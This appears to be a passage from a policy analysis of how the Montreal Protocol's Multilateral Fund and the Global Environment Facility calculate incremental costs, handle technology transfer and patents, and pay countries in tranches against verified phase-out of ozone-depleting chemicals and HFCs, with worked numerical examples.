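Doubling P doubled a country's score, while doubling B raised it by about 74 per cent. Doubling the income index lowered the score by less than 3 per cent, although the Facility has since given income more weight. So a poor country with rich forests and competent ministries could expect more money than an equally poor country with neither.

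The formula does not measure what a country would gain by staying outside a treaty, so it cannot ensure that a payment meets the participation constraint. A country that would have joined anyway might receive a large allocation, while a reluctant one might receive too little to persuade its government to join. The Facility was designed to divide a limited budget among countries that had mostly joined already, and for that purpose a published formula is easier to defend than a separate negotiation with each government.

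### Russia's missed deadline

In Russia and other former Soviet states, the Facility came closest to playing the Multilateral Fund's role. The Montreal Protocol classed most of these countries as developed, so they had no grace period, no contingency clause and no claim on the fund. They were supposed to stop using CFCs by 1996, while their economies were shrinking and their factories were short of money. Russia announced in 1995 that it could not meet the deadline.

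The other parties refused to excuse Russia. They restricted its exports of the controlled chemicals to certain countries over its objections, but recommended that it receive funding to help it comply. The Facility, which wasn't part of the Protocol's own financial mechanism, paid more than $200 million for most of the conversion work in some 18 countries in the region. A separate group of donors helped to pay Russian producers to close, and Russia's CFC production ended in late 2000.

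Russia obtained help without a contingency clause because the other parties preferred paying to leaving a large producer in breach. An Article 5 party with a clause but a negligible share of CFC use would have had less bargaining power. Rewarding a country for missing a deadline could encourage others to miss theirs, but the export restrictions and the supervision of Russia's progress made its example unattractive.

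### How much hold the Facility has

The Facility had leverage over recipients in the ozone work because the Protocol set limits in tonnes and had a committee to check them. The other treaties it serves mostly call for developing countries to produce plans and reports and make general efforts to protect nature or reduce emissions. The Facility can refuse a weak project or stop paying for one that goes wrong. But since these treaties may set no national target, a country can complete every project without meeting one.

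The Multilateral Fund is tied to a single treaty, whose parties set the limits, approve the fund's budget and decide what to do about countries that miss their targets. Donors can therefore make funding depend on a country's performance, and recipients can insist on funding as a condition of meeting their targets. The Facility's recipients deal with one body over grants and several others over their treaty duties, so both links are weaker.

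Evaluations of the Facility support some of the early complaints. An independent evaluation of the pilot, completed in 1993, found that the Facility had rushed to approve projects before it had a clear strategy, and that developing countries had too little say. The Facility's own evaluators later found that its first allocation formula was too complicated. Countries with individual allocations used their money much more readily than the smaller recipients that shared one.

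The evaluators also concluded that the ozone grants had made an important contribution to ending CFC use in the former communist countries, though illegal trade and old stocks of halons remained problems. They have rated the outcomes of about four in five of the Facility's completed projects satisfactory, but judged fewer likely to last. They rate each project against its own objectives, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether the money persuaded a government to accept duties it would otherwise have refused.

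## From 1991: calculating agreed incremental cost

Before the Multilateral Fund could pay agreed incremental costs, its Executive Committee had to decide how to measure them. Tina Birmpili (2023), in *Funding for Good*, describes agreed incremental cost as the difference between the status quo and compliance with the Protocol. A factory's invoices show what compliance costs, but nobody can observe what the factory would have spent without the treaty. The committee therefore built up a set of rules for calculating a figure.

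For a single factory, the rules amount roughly to

G = (K + tR − S) × (1 − f) × (1 − x).

Here G is the grant and K is the one-off cost of conversion, such as new machines and training. R is the extra running cost per year, which the fund covers for only t years, and S is what the conversion saves over the same period. The last two terms remove the share f of the firm owned in developed countries and the share x of its output sold there, because the fund exists to help developing countries, and foreign parent companies and customers can pay their own share. The committee's export rule works in bands, so the term for x is an approximation. A ceiling in dollars per kilogram of chemical then limits the result.

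### What the fund will and won't pay for

In 1992 the parties adopted the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs*, which sorts eligible costs by who bears them. A company that makes the chemicals can claim for converting its plant or building a replacement of equal capacity. It can also claim for patents, designs, royalties, retraining and the research needed to adapt a technology to local conditions. If it retires a plant early without replacing it, it can claim for the idle capacity. A company that uses the chemicals, such as a refrigerator maker, can make similar claims and also claim for the higher price of its raw materials. For end use, the list covers the early replacement of users' equipment and the collection, recycling and destruction of old chemicals.

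The list includes patents because the treaty article that created the fund provides for them, as C2ES's *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund* points out. A patent owner can still refuse to grant a license.

The list also sets out how to choose between projects. The committee should prefer the most cost-effective option, which protects donors, and consider how to avoid deindustrialisation and the loss of export revenue, which protects recipients. Extra running costs count only for "a transition period to be defined", which the committee defines sector by sector.

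The 1992 list does not include lost profit. A firm can claim for machinery that it scraps early, but not for what it would have earned by running that machinery for another decade. This matters little to a refrigerator maker, which still sells refrigerators after converting, but much more to a chemical producer that has to close. When the parties added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the treaty in 2016, they expressly allowed producers, but not other firms, to claim profit lost by shutting plants or cutting output.

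The fund also does not pay for capacity built after a cut-off date. For CFCs the date was 25 July 1995, so the additional CFC refrigerator lines that Chinese planners wanted in 1996 would not have qualified. For hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the first generation of substitutes, it was 21 September 2007. For HFCs it is the start of 2020 or 2024, depending on the country. A cut-off date weakens the incentive to use the grace period to build factories that donors will later pay to close. But the CFC date came four years after the fund opened, so anything built before then still qualified.

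A factory that has already received one grant can apply for another. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, firms that switched from CFCs or HCFCs to HFCs can apply for funding to replace the HFCs on the same terms as firms converting for the first time. HFCs don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and the earlier grants had helped to spread their use.

### A refrigerator factory

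Suppose a factory makes 400,000 refrigerators a year and puts 100 grams of HFC in each, or 40,000 kilograms in total. It plans to switch to isobutane, which hardly warms the climate but is flammable, so it needs new charging machines, ventilation and leak detectors. Owners in developed countries hold 20 per cent of the firm, which sells 25 per cent of its output there. All the amounts in this example are invented except the ceiling.

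| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Charging machines, ventilation and leak detectors | $440,000 |
| Training and safety checks | $60,000 |
| Design and licence fees | $20,000 |
| Dearer compressors for one year, at $0.50 a refrigerator | $200,000 |
| Saving on refrigerant for one year, at $0.30 a refrigerator | −$120,000 |
| Incremental cost | $600,000 |
| Cost per kilogram of HFC phased out | $15.00 |
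| Ceiling of $13.76 per kilogram × 40,000 kilograms | $550,400 |
| After removing 20 per cent for foreign ownership | $440,320 |
| After removing 25 per cent for exports | $330,240 |

The ceiling comes from the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), the Protocol's body of experts. The committee calls the ceiling a cost-effectiveness threshold. In 1995 it set the same $13.76 threshold for refrigerators that used CFCs, and inflation has since roughly halved what that sum buys.

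The order of the steps affects the grant. The table applies the ceiling before the deductions, as TEAP's model does. If the deductions came first, the cost would fall to $360,000, or $9.00 a kilogram. That is below the ceiling, so the factory would receive nearly $30,000 more.

The factory has to pay the remaining $269,760 itself, as well as the full net running cost of $80,000 a year from the second year. It might well prefer to keep using HFCs, but the participation constraint applies to the government, which joins the treaty and can then ban them. The grant makes the ban easier to impose, even if some firms still lose from it.

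### Why the cost has to be agreed

The factory's managers know its costs better than anyone on the committee, and they have a reason to overstate them. To calculate the incremental cost, the committee would also need to know what the factory would have done otherwise, and even honest managers may not know that. If the old charging machines were due for replacement in two years anyway, the true incremental cost includes only the expense of buying new ones early.

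Because the costs need only be "agreed", the committee can avoid this inquiry. Donors and recipients accept a list of costs, a period, a cut-off date and a ceiling, and anyone can then check an application against them. Birmpili reports that the committee has always decided by consensus, so neither side can say that the other imposed the result. Such a rule may overpay firms with low costs and underpay those with high costs.

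The fund can overpay by a wide margin if it treats a cost ceiling as a price. For China's remaining HCFC use in industrial and commercial refrigeration, roughly 13,500 tonnes, the guideline ceiling of $15.21 a kilogram gives about $206 million. TEAP puts the cost of past Chinese projects in that sector at $6.97 a kilogram, which gives $94 million. In the other countries TEAP examined, past projects averaged $14.57, close to the guideline. Paying every country the ceiling rate would therefore suit small producers reasonably well but overpay China, whose factories are large enough to convert cheaply. These past costs reflect what the committee negotiated, so they may not match what firms spent.

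### From one factory to a national bill

Every three years TEAP estimates what the fund will need by applying the same logic to whole countries. It takes the amount of a chemical that a country must stop using, divides it among sectors, and multiplies each part by that sector's cost per kilogram. It then subtracts 15 per cent from manufacturing costs for foreign ownership and adds an average of 9.6 per cent for the agencies that run the projects.

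The HCFC estimate is the easiest to follow. Developing countries must cut HCFC use to 2.5 per cent of its 2009–2010 average by 2030, and may use the remainder, mainly to service old equipment, until 2040. Most already have grants to finish the job. TEAP's estimate for 15 of the larger countries that don't, China included, runs as follows in millions of dollars:

| | At past project costs | At guideline costs |
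|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 169.2 | 314.5 |
| Manufacturing after the 15 per cent deduction | 143.8 | 267.3 |
| Servicing, at $4.80 a kilogram | 194.1 | 194.1 |
| Both | 337.9 | 461.5 |
| Both, with agency fees | 370.3 | 505.8 |

TEAP prepared both columns because the parties had asked, in UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/6*, for a range of costs that reflected historical experience as well as the committee's thresholds. Donors had an obvious interest in the first column, which is $135 million lower.

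HFCs are more complicated because countries are reducing them in stages. Most developing countries must be 10 per cent below their baseline by 2029 and 30 per cent below by 2035. India, Pakistan, Iran and several Gulf states have a later schedule, with a freeze in 2028 and a 10 per cent cut by 2032. Too few HFC projects have been completed to give reliable past costs, so TEAP used the committee's ceilings and filled the gaps with its own estimates. The figures range from $5.10 a kilogram for servicing to $16.50 for commercial refrigeration, with home air conditioners at $13.60.

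The baseline is itself negotiated. It equals a country's average HFC use over three years plus 65 per cent of its old HCFC baseline, which leaves room for equipment that would switch from HCFCs to HFCs. Imagine a country with average HFC use of 600 tonnes and an HCFC component of 400. Its baseline is 1,000 tonnes and its limit for 2029 is 900. If it now uses 850, it already complies. But TEAP's model counts reductions from the baseline, so under it the fund would still pay for 100 tonnes, or $510,000 at the servicing rate. If the fund counted from actual use, it would owe nothing. The parties are still discussing which starting point to use.

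TEAP's full estimate for 2027 to 2029 runs from $1,282 million to $1,755 million. More than half of the gap, about $268 million, comes from timing, because the high estimate includes money for countries' HFC reduction plans that would be paid after 2029 in the low estimate. The choice of HCFC costs accounts for another $122 million. Higher ceilings for small manufacturers, which can receive 32 per cent more in refrigeration and 40 per cent more in foam, add only $23 million. Most of the rest is for energy efficiency.

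TEAP has doubts about its 15 per cent deduction for foreign ownership. Small firms must be wholly locally owned to get the higher ceilings, so their grants have no foreign share to subtract. In earlier HCFC plans, countries also tended to leave foreign-owned firms until later stages, which affects the timing of payments. TEAP also left out project management offices, which typically add 5 to 10 per cent. It calculates that correcting for both the deduction and this omission could raise the estimate by around 15 per cent, or more than $260 million at the top of the range. The parties are due to settle the budget in November 2026.

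### Small countries and better refrigerators

Developing countries mainly complain that the rules leave out costs they really face. The case is clearest for the smallest countries, which have few factories and use more than 90 per cent of their HFCs for servicing. Their main tasks are training technicians and setting up HFC trade controls. TEAP found that activities with fixed costs take up 30 to 60 per cent of their funding. A country that gave up one tonne of HFCs at $5.10 a kilogram would receive $5,100, which would hardly pay for a training course. The committee therefore gives these countries fixed sums instead, starting at $135,000 for the first stage. TEAP still warns that little may remain for new technology after they have paid for training and administration.

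Another complaint concerns improvements that the treaty doesn't require. A factory rebuilding its production line could fit its refrigerators with parts that use less electricity, but the households that buy the refrigerators would get most of the saving, so the factory has little reason to spend the money itself. Donors can reply that the fund exists to secure compliance and that paying for better products would lead it to modernise whole industries. The list's preference for the most cost-effective option supports their argument.

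Two campaign groups, the Environmental Investigation Agency and the Natural Resources Defense Council, recommended as a compromise that the committee consider cost-effective "avoidable technology upgrades" for energy efficiency, at up to 25 per cent above the threshold (EIA and NRDC, 2018). The committee has since set aside separate sums for efficiency work: $20 million for pilot projects, $100 million for manufacturing, and $40 million that includes a revolving fund. By keeping this money separate, the committee can support more efficient refrigerators without admitting that their extra cost is part of the cost of complying.

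The rules also give a firm little reason to reveal that it could convert for less than the ceiling. Desai and Mathur, in *Market-based instruments for the implementation of the Montreal Protocol in developing countries*, argue that market-based methods would phase out more of the chemicals for the same money. If firms had to bid for grants, for example, the fund could accept the cheapest offers first. But they also want governments to set enforceable limits on each firm's use, which would have been hard in a country like India, where the government did not know how to find all the users.

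### The Global Environment Facility's baseline

The Global Environment Facility used the same term for the costs it covers, which are the additional costs of turning a project with national benefits into one with global benefits. These are much harder to measure than the difference in cost between two ways of making the same refrigerator. A forest reserve may protect a city's water supply, which the government would want anyway, along with rare species that matter to the rest of the world. The same fence and rangers protect both, so it is hard to say how much of their cost is additional.

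Suppose the reserve costs $10 million. If the government would have spent $6 million anyway to protect the water, the incremental cost is $4 million. If it would have spent only $2 million, the incremental cost is $8 million. The government therefore has an incentive to report the lower figure, as with conditional pledges under the Paris Agreement. The Facility can't check the government's figure by counting tonnes of a chemical.

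The GEF Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of Incremental Cost Assessment* (2007) found that the calculations had become largely a formality. The evaluators reviewed project documents, surveyed people who worked on the projects and interviewed 55 of them. Many interviewees saw the split between local and global benefits as artificial, and some thought it impossible to calculate. Officials usually settled the Facility's contribution early, based on the money available, the country and the agency's interest in the project. Consultants or agency staff then wrote a calculation to match. About 64 per cent of projects covered only three of the six elements the Facility's rules required.

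The Facility had tried to develop a consistent method through a research programme that began in 1993, but the programme was inactive by 1999 and the Facility cancelled it in 2003 with much of its budget unspent. The evaluators recommended dropping the calculation and keeping the underlying reasoning, which meant identifying a project's global benefits and showing that the money was additional to existing funds. The Facility's council agreed in December 2006 that the existing process added nothing to the quality of projects, and ordered a reform. By then the Facility had begun to allocate money by formula, which fixed many countries' sums before anyone designed a project.

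Both funds used negotiation to settle incremental costs that nobody could measure. The ozone fund's negotiators agreed on general rules and applied them to thousands of factories. The Facility's officials in effect negotiated the sum for each project and then used the rules to justify it.

### Paying the market price for HFC-23

Carbon markets offered a way to avoid calculating costs. Under the Clean Development Mechanism of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases, that it kept out of the air. Governments and companies in rich countries bought the credits to meet their own targets. The seller received the market price, whatever the reduction had cost.

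HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making the common refrigerant HCFC-22, was the extreme case. A plant can capture and burn it cheaply, but under the rules of the time each tonne counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Michael Wara (2007), in *Is the global carbon market working?*, estimated that the credits from these projects would be worth €4.7 billion. Paying producers directly for the equipment and its operation would have cost less than €100 million, so the credits were worth about 47 times the cost. Producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

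A plant had reason to produce more HFC-23 so that it could be paid for destroying it. If 3 per cent of a plant's output is HFC-23, each tonne of HCFC-22 comes with 30 kilograms of it. Destroying that amount would earn 351 credits, worth €3,510 at €10 each. A plant that improved its process and halved the waste would lose half of that income. To prevent this problem, the mechanism's rules limited credits to established plants and capped both the output and the proportion of waste that could earn credits.

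The caps helped, but firms adjusted to them. Lambert Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, compared periods when plants could claim credits with periods when they could not. Plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits, which suggests they could have avoided producing some of the gas they were paid to burn. Total production of HCFC-22 also seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules. HCFC-22 damages the ozone layer, so the credits rewarded production of a chemical that the Montreal Protocol was about to phase out. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

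Wara's alternative, paying producers' actual costs, was close to what the Multilateral Fund already did, and the fund now covers HFC-23 too. For 2027 to 2029, TEAP's estimates include $8 million for a project in India and $1.6 million for existing ones in Argentina and Mexico. The plants and periods differ from those Wara studied, so the totals are not directly comparable, but the fund's average cost across all its work also suggests that paying actual costs is less expensive. Birmpili puts that average at 7 US cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided between 1995 and 2021.

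## From 1990: technology transfer and patents

Paying a factory's actual costs works only if someone will sell the factory what it needs. Makers of charging machines and leak detectors were glad to sell them, but a chemical company might earn more by exporting a new refrigerant than by teaching a competitor to make it. India had pressed for the technology as well as the money, and the parties promised both in the London amendment of 1990.

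### What the treaties promised

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10A* reproduces the Montreal Protocol's one-sentence promise on technology transfer. Each party must take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best available safe substitutes and related technology reach developing countries quickly. The transfers must also take place "under fair and most favourable conditions".

This is a duty to try, so a government breaks it only by neglecting a practicable step, and the article doesn't list any. It also doesn't set a price, mention patents or define "fair". A patent owner could call the market price fair, while a buyer could argue that "most favourable" means a lower price.

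UNEP's executive director had proposed both promises in the same words on 25 June 1990. The Climate Convention deals with technology transfer in Article 4(5). Under either treaty's contingency clause, failing to share technology could in principle matter as much as failing to pay.

### Why governments could not simply hand it over

The governments that made these promises mostly did not own the technology. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for twenty years from the date of filing, but only in the country that granted it. In return, the owner has to publish the invention. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chemical plant, such as how to keep a catalyst working or limit an unwanted by-product, never appears in a patent. Companies keep this knowledge as trade secrets, which have no expiry date.

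No single government controlled all of this. The United States could subsidise a licence or press an American company to grant one, but it could not cancel that company's patent in India. The Indian government could issue a compulsory licence, which allows a local firm to use a patent without the owner's consent, normally for a fee. But such a licence covers only the patent, so the firm would still have to work out the unpublished parts of the technology itself or hire someone who knew them.

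A patent owner also has something like a participation constraint. Suppose an Indian company would earn $15 million by making a patented refrigerant, and its sales would cost the owner $8 million in lost business. Any fee between $8 million and $15 million leaves both better off. But if the company could also undercut the owner in other markets, the owner's loss might rise to $20 million while the company's earnings stayed at $15 million. The owner would then need a fee of at least $20 million, which is more than the company would earn.

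The owner might then refuse, forbid exports, or demand a share of the business to get some of the profit. A government that had expected "most favourable conditions" would probably object to all three, even if the owner was only avoiding a loss.

A fund could close the gap by adding $5 million. But if it offered the same $5 million in the first case, where a deal was already possible, the most the Indian company could pay would rise from $15 million to $20 million, and the owner could bargain for part of the increase. This is a good reason for the Multilateral Fund not to pay whatever an owner asks, even though its eligible costs include patents and royalties.

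Buying the finished chemical avoids the negotiation, but the extra expense can last longer. If a factory used 50,000 kilograms of refrigerant a year and paid $20 a kilogram extra for a patented one, it would spend an extra $1 million a year, or $10 million if the patent had ten years left. The fund pays extra running costs only for a limited period, so if that period were one year, the factory or its customers would pay the other $9 million.

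A patent can therefore leave a country able to comply with the treaty but unhappy with the terms. Importing the substitute protects the ozone layer as much as making it domestically, but a country with its own chemical industry would lose production and jobs, which could affect whether its government wants to join.

### A patented refrigerant for cars

A rule in one market can raise the value of a patent everywhere, as happened with HFO-1234yf, a refrigerant for car air conditioners. It replaces HFC-134a, which warms the climate 1,300 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By the same measure, HFO-1234yf warms the climate less than carbon dioxide does, and car makers can adopt it with few changes to their equipment.

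The European Union created much of the demand. Autocar Professional's *Honeywell inks pact with Navin Fluorine to increase supply* explains that EU rules limited refrigerants to a warming effect 150 times that of carbon dioxide, first in new types of car from 2013 and then in all new cars from 2017. HFC-134a was far over the limit. A Chinese or Indian company that wanted to sell cars in Europe had to meet the same standard, even though its own country had no duty to cut HFCs at the time.

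India gained the ability to make HFO-1234yf through a commercial deal. The American company Honeywell signed a supply agreement and a technology licence with Navin Fluorine, an Indian chemical producer, according to *Honeywell partners with Indian firm* by APCTT, a United Nations centre for technology transfer in Asia and the Pacific. The licence covered Honeywell's proprietary process technologies, so Navin gained more than permission to use a patent.

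The deal shows that a patent owner may choose to share its technology with a producer in a developing country when the owner needs more supply. It is weaker evidence that Article 10A works, because Honeywell had a commercial reason to sign. A licence for one producer also does not necessarily give other Indian companies the technology, or make the refrigerant cheaper for Indian car makers.

Another option is to choose an unpatented refrigerant. A paper on propane air conditioning for cars, hosted on the Ozone Secretariat's website, lists the absence of "monopoly patents" among propane's advantages, along with its low price and wide availability. Because propane is flammable, the system in the paper uses only a small amount and keeps it out of the passenger compartment, using a second fluid to carry the cooling inside. Avoiding the patent therefore requires different equipment, whereas HFO-1234yf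 works with much of the equipment car makers already use.

### Did patents slow the phase-down?

IGSD, an environmental group that campaigns for faster cuts in HFCs, argues in *Cooling India with Less Warming* (2014) that patents have not historically prevented developing countries from expanding production of chemicals under the Protocol. It gives two reasons. Developing countries start later, so patents have often expired by the time they need the technology. Where patents remain, companies can buy licences, form joint ventures or merge with firms that own the rights. Some owners charge nothing, as the Japanese company Daikin did for certain uses of HFC-32, a refrigerant for air conditioners.

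Other companies may not be as generous with their patents as Daikin. Daikin sells air conditioners as well as refrigerants, so it could gain if other manufacturers adopted the same refrigerant and made it the industry standard. A company that sells only refrigerants has less reason to give up its licence fees.

The argument about expired patents depends on the dates. Developed countries began cutting HFCs in 2019, most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024, and India's group has until 2028. Those gaps of five and nine years are much shorter than the life of a patent. A refrigerant patented in 2008 would be free to copy when India's freeze begins, but one patented in 2018 would be protected until 2038. Even when waiting works, countries keep using the older chemical until the patent expires, which adds to warming.

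The phase-down has gone fairly well so far. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and in developing countries they began to fall in 2023. Its summary of the remaining challenges covers rapid growth in demand for cooling, leaks from old equipment, safety standards for medical inhalers and the lack of good alternatives in some fire-fighting systems, but it does not list patents.

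Patents are therefore unlikely to have blocked the whole phase-down, but they may have delayed parts of it. The first targets are modest, and countries can meet them by starting with products that have unpatented substitutes, such as household refrigerators, which can use isobutane. Patents could matter more later, when countries reach the uses that are harder to convert.

Patents, skills and scale are also hard to separate, because a company often needs all of them. Navin could use Honeywell's process because it already had chemical engineers and plants, and demand from car makers gave it a reason to invest. A free licence to make refrigerant would be valuable to a company like Navin but of little use to a small workshop that repairs air conditioners, where technicians need to know how to handle a flammable refrigerant.

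### The climate talks create a centre

The parties to the Climate Convention set up a Technology Mechanism in 2010. It consists of a policy committee and the Climate Technology Centre and Network. When developing countries request technical help, the centre helps them identify the technologies they need, write policies, train staff and prepare projects that might attract finance. UNEP has hosted the centre from the start, and the network has about 985 member organisations.

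The centre has reached many countries with little money. According to the UNFCCC secretariat's *Evaluation of proposals for hosting the Climate Technology Centre* (2026), UNEP secured $117.26 million for it during the first hosting period. The centre responded to more than 450 requests and helped 115 countries. That is about $1 million a country over more than a decade, which can pay for a study or a training programme but seldom for a factory.

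Its term was due to end in 2026, but the parties extended it to 2041 and invited organisations to bid to host it. Only six of the 22 bids contained all the required information, and two made the shortlist. UNEP proposed a five-year budget of $106.2 million. A joint bid from two other UN agencies, UNIDO and UNOPS, estimated $23 million for the secretariat and another $46 million for technical assistance and other activities.

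Little of the $106.2 million budget was certain. UNEP offered $4.81 million, of which $3.35 million was already secured for an existing programme and $1.33 million was staff time, office space and services. Only $125,000 was new cash from UNEP. The rest of the budget has to come mainly from other sources. UNFCCC's *Host of the Climate Technology Centre* told prospective bidders that the centre is not part of the Climate Convention's budget and that its host is responsible for raising the money.

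In June 2026 governments were still divided over who should pay. A draft decision, UNFCCC's *Host of the Climate Technology Centre* (2026), contained two options, neither of which would oblige countries to pay. One listed many possible sources of funding, including philanthropists and private companies, and invited countries "in a position to do so" to contribute. The other invited developed countries to provide "adequate, predictable and sustained" funding.

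At their conference in Antalya in November 2026, the parties chose UNEP as host for five years from the start of a new hosting agreement. Their decision welcomed the estimate of $106.2 million, which Libnanews notes is a proposed budget, not an amount paid. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, called the decision the most significant of the conference's seven on technology. They wrote for the Third World Network, which is critical of developed countries' positions, and considered the conference's results weak overall.

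Even if UNEP raises the full sum, it will have about $21 million a year. TEAP's lower estimate for the Multilateral Fund in 2027 to 2029 is about $427 million a year, or twenty times as much, for a much narrower problem. The centre can advise a government on which technology to choose, but the government will usually have to find the money elsewhere.

Projects often struggle to find finance, even with expert help. Between 2016 and 2023, while UNIDO helped to host the Private Financing Advisory Network, the network supported 869 projects and raised $2.16 billion for 168 of them, or about one in five. These figures suggest that many projects would lack the money to use a technology even if access to it were free, although they do not measure how often patents are an obstacle.

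### When the technology is the danger

Sharing refrigerant technology usually serves the treaty's purpose. When another factory learns to make or use a substitute, demand for the older chemical falls. The patent owner's loss is commercial, so money can compensate for it. The substitutes have their own risks, since propane is flammable and HFO-1234yf breaks down into a persistent acid. But training and equipment can control the fire risk, and governments can restrict a chemical that turns out to be harmful, as they are now doing with HFCs.

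Some technologies become more dangerous as more people learn to use them. For these, the trade secrets and scarce skills that hinder technology transfer under Article 10A would act as safeguards, and a payment in technology could increase the risk that the treaty was meant to reduce. If the recipient country then broke its promises, donors could withhold next year's grant but could not take back what its engineers had learned.

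Negotiators could offer the product without the ability to make it, such as supervised use of a frontier AI model instead of the model itself. India's objection in 1990 would still apply, because a country that accepted would depend on a foreign supplier that could later raise the price or cut off access.

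## From 1997: tranches paid against verified phase-out

For most of the 1990s the Multilateral Fund paid to convert factories one at a time. A converted factory stopped using CFCs, but its grant put no limit on CFCs in the rest of the country. In 1997 the fund's Executive Committee began moving to multi-year national agreements. Under these, a government accepts a yearly ceiling on its country's use or production, and the fund pays in tranches, releasing each one only after a check that the country has stayed under the ceiling.

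### Why factory grants were not enough

Suppose a country uses 1,000 tonnes of CFCs and the fund converts factories that use 200. If the other factories expand their use by 300 tonnes, the fund can truthfully report 200 tonnes phased out while national use rises to 1,100. China's use had nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, and growth on that scale could easily exceed the cuts from a few conversions.

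Factory grants were also slow. The agencies had spent $434 million by the end of 1998, while approvals had reached $1,037 million by November 1999, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999). The committee approved 606 projects and activities in 1999. It caused some of the delay itself by withholding money for recycling refrigerants until a country had passed laws to control imports. In July 1999 it encouraged agencies and governments to group projects together or cover whole sectors.

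It had already tried this with China's halon industry, in a plan approved in November 1997. By the end of 1998 halons made up 30,886 of the 86,180 ODP tonnes that the fund's projects had eliminated worldwide. An ODP tonne is the amount of a chemical that destroys as much ozone as one tonne of CFC-11.

### China's production closure

In March 1999 the committee agreed to pay China $150 million over ten years to reduce and then close its entire CFC production capacity. It approved $21.8 million that year for the first two tranches, leaving more than 85 per cent of the money for later. Under a similar agreement that November, India would receive $82 million over ten years to close its CFC production and, eventually, its HCFC production capacity.

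Controlling production was easier than finding every user, because a country might have a few dozen CFC plants but many thousands of workshops that used the chemical. As supply shrank, its price would rise and push even unregistered firms towards substitutes, and once production stopped, the workshops could no longer buy it. A single sum for the industry also spared negotiators from arguing over each plant's lost profits, which the fund's 1992 list of eligible costs did not cover.

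China ended ordinary CFC production in 2007, before the treaty's 2010 deadline. The World Bank (2014) says the closure contributed directly to worldwide compliance. The Bank ran the project for the fund, so it was partly judging its own work, but the claim is plausible because China was such a large producer.

The committee later reopened the Chinese and Indian agreements so that plants could make pharmaceutical-grade CFCs for asthma inhalers abroad. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010) sets out the checks. Auditors had to compare the raw materials a plant consumed with the CFCs it made, exported and destroyed, and to examine orders and invoices from the inhaler makers. The fund's secretariat would separately ask each importing country how much had arrived. The committee could apply the penalty clause to any excess. Accounting this detailed is practical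 for a handful of chemical plants but would hardly be practical for every firm that makes foam.

### The terms of an agreement

The same 2010 report contains the committee's model agreement for HCFCs. A government accepts a yearly maximum for its HCFC use, which may be stricter than the treaty's own limit. It also gives up any claim to further funding for use above the final ceiling. In return, the committee promises that later decisions about funding elsewhere will not change the agreed sum.

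A tranche depends on four conditions, which the country must meet at least 60 days before the committee's meeting:

- It has met its target in every year for which data are due.
- An independent body has verified this, unless the committee has waived the check.
- It has reported on earlier work, made significant progress and spent more than 20 per cent of the previous tranche.
- The committee has approved its plan for the next period.

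The government can move money between activities and report the change afterwards if it affects less than 30 per cent of the last approved tranche and breaks none of the fund's rules. Larger changes need approval in advance. This flexibility suits an agreement that pays for a national result, because officials can drop a failing training scheme and spend the money on customs officers instead. At the end, the government returns any unspent money.

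The verification has two weak points. The agency running the country's projects chooses the verifier, after consulting the government, and has some interest in a favourable report because it earns fees from the agreement. The committee also decided to check only a 20 per cent sample of the smallest users, those with baselines of 360 tonnes or less, each year. That saves money where little is at stake, but it leaves most of these countries without an outside check in any given year.

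China's updated HCFC agreement, as printed by UNEP, also required the government, from late 2012, to confirm that it had an enforceable system of licences and quotas before it could receive another tranche. The agreement capped China's HCFC use at 16,979 ODP tonnes in 2015. The World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018) reports that China met the cap and that the first stage of its plan received $365 million.

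A separate 2013 agreement covered HCFC production and offered China up to $385 million. China promised to dismantle production lines that made HCFCs only for controlled uses. According to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*, it also promised that plants receiving money would not switch to making HCFCs as an ingredient for other chemicals. The treaty does not limit that use, so without the promise a plant could have taken the money and kept running. The fund also paid to retire idle capacity, which owners might otherwise have restarted.

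Timing matters most at the end of a plan, when the committee has little money left to withhold. It schedules the last tranche for after it has seen the data for a key target year. In HCFC plans, it also holds back 10 per cent of the money for equipment servicing until that tranche. A country that receives $4 million for servicing would still have $400,000 at stake in the final year.

HFC plans use much the same method. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) lists the minimum terms for work on servicing. A country must commit to at least the first 10 per cent cut without asking for more money. With each request for a tranche, it must report on the previous one and submit a work plan for the next.

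### A missed target

The model agreement leaves the penalty rate blank, to be set in each country's agreement. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has agreed to a rate of $60,000 per ODP tonne and exceeds its limit by 6 per cent.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Limit for the year | 100 ODP tonnes |
| Verified use | 106 ODP tonnes |
| Excess | 6 ODP tonnes |
| Penalty at $60,000 per ODP tonne | $360,000 |
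| Tranche due | $800,000 |
| Tranche after the full penalty | $440,000 |

The country loses its right to receive the $800,000 on the original date. The committee may release the money on a new schedule once the country shows that it has met all the obligations attached to that tranche. The committee decides whether to take all, part or none of the $360,000. If the country is 2 ODP tonnes over the limit the next year as well, it could lose another $120,000.

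Whether that penalty is enough to deter a country depends on what compliance would have cost. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) puts developing countries' HCFC use at 12,857 ODP tonnes, or 218,555 tonnes by weight, so one ODP tonne is about 17 tonnes by weight. At the $4.80 a kilogram that TEAP uses for servicing, eliminating one ODP tonne costs about $82,000. Avoiding the 6 excess tonnes would have cost about $490,000, which is more than the penalty. If the penalty rate is below $82,000 per ODP tonne, the country might do better to overshoot, unless the delay and the embarrassment outweigh the savings.

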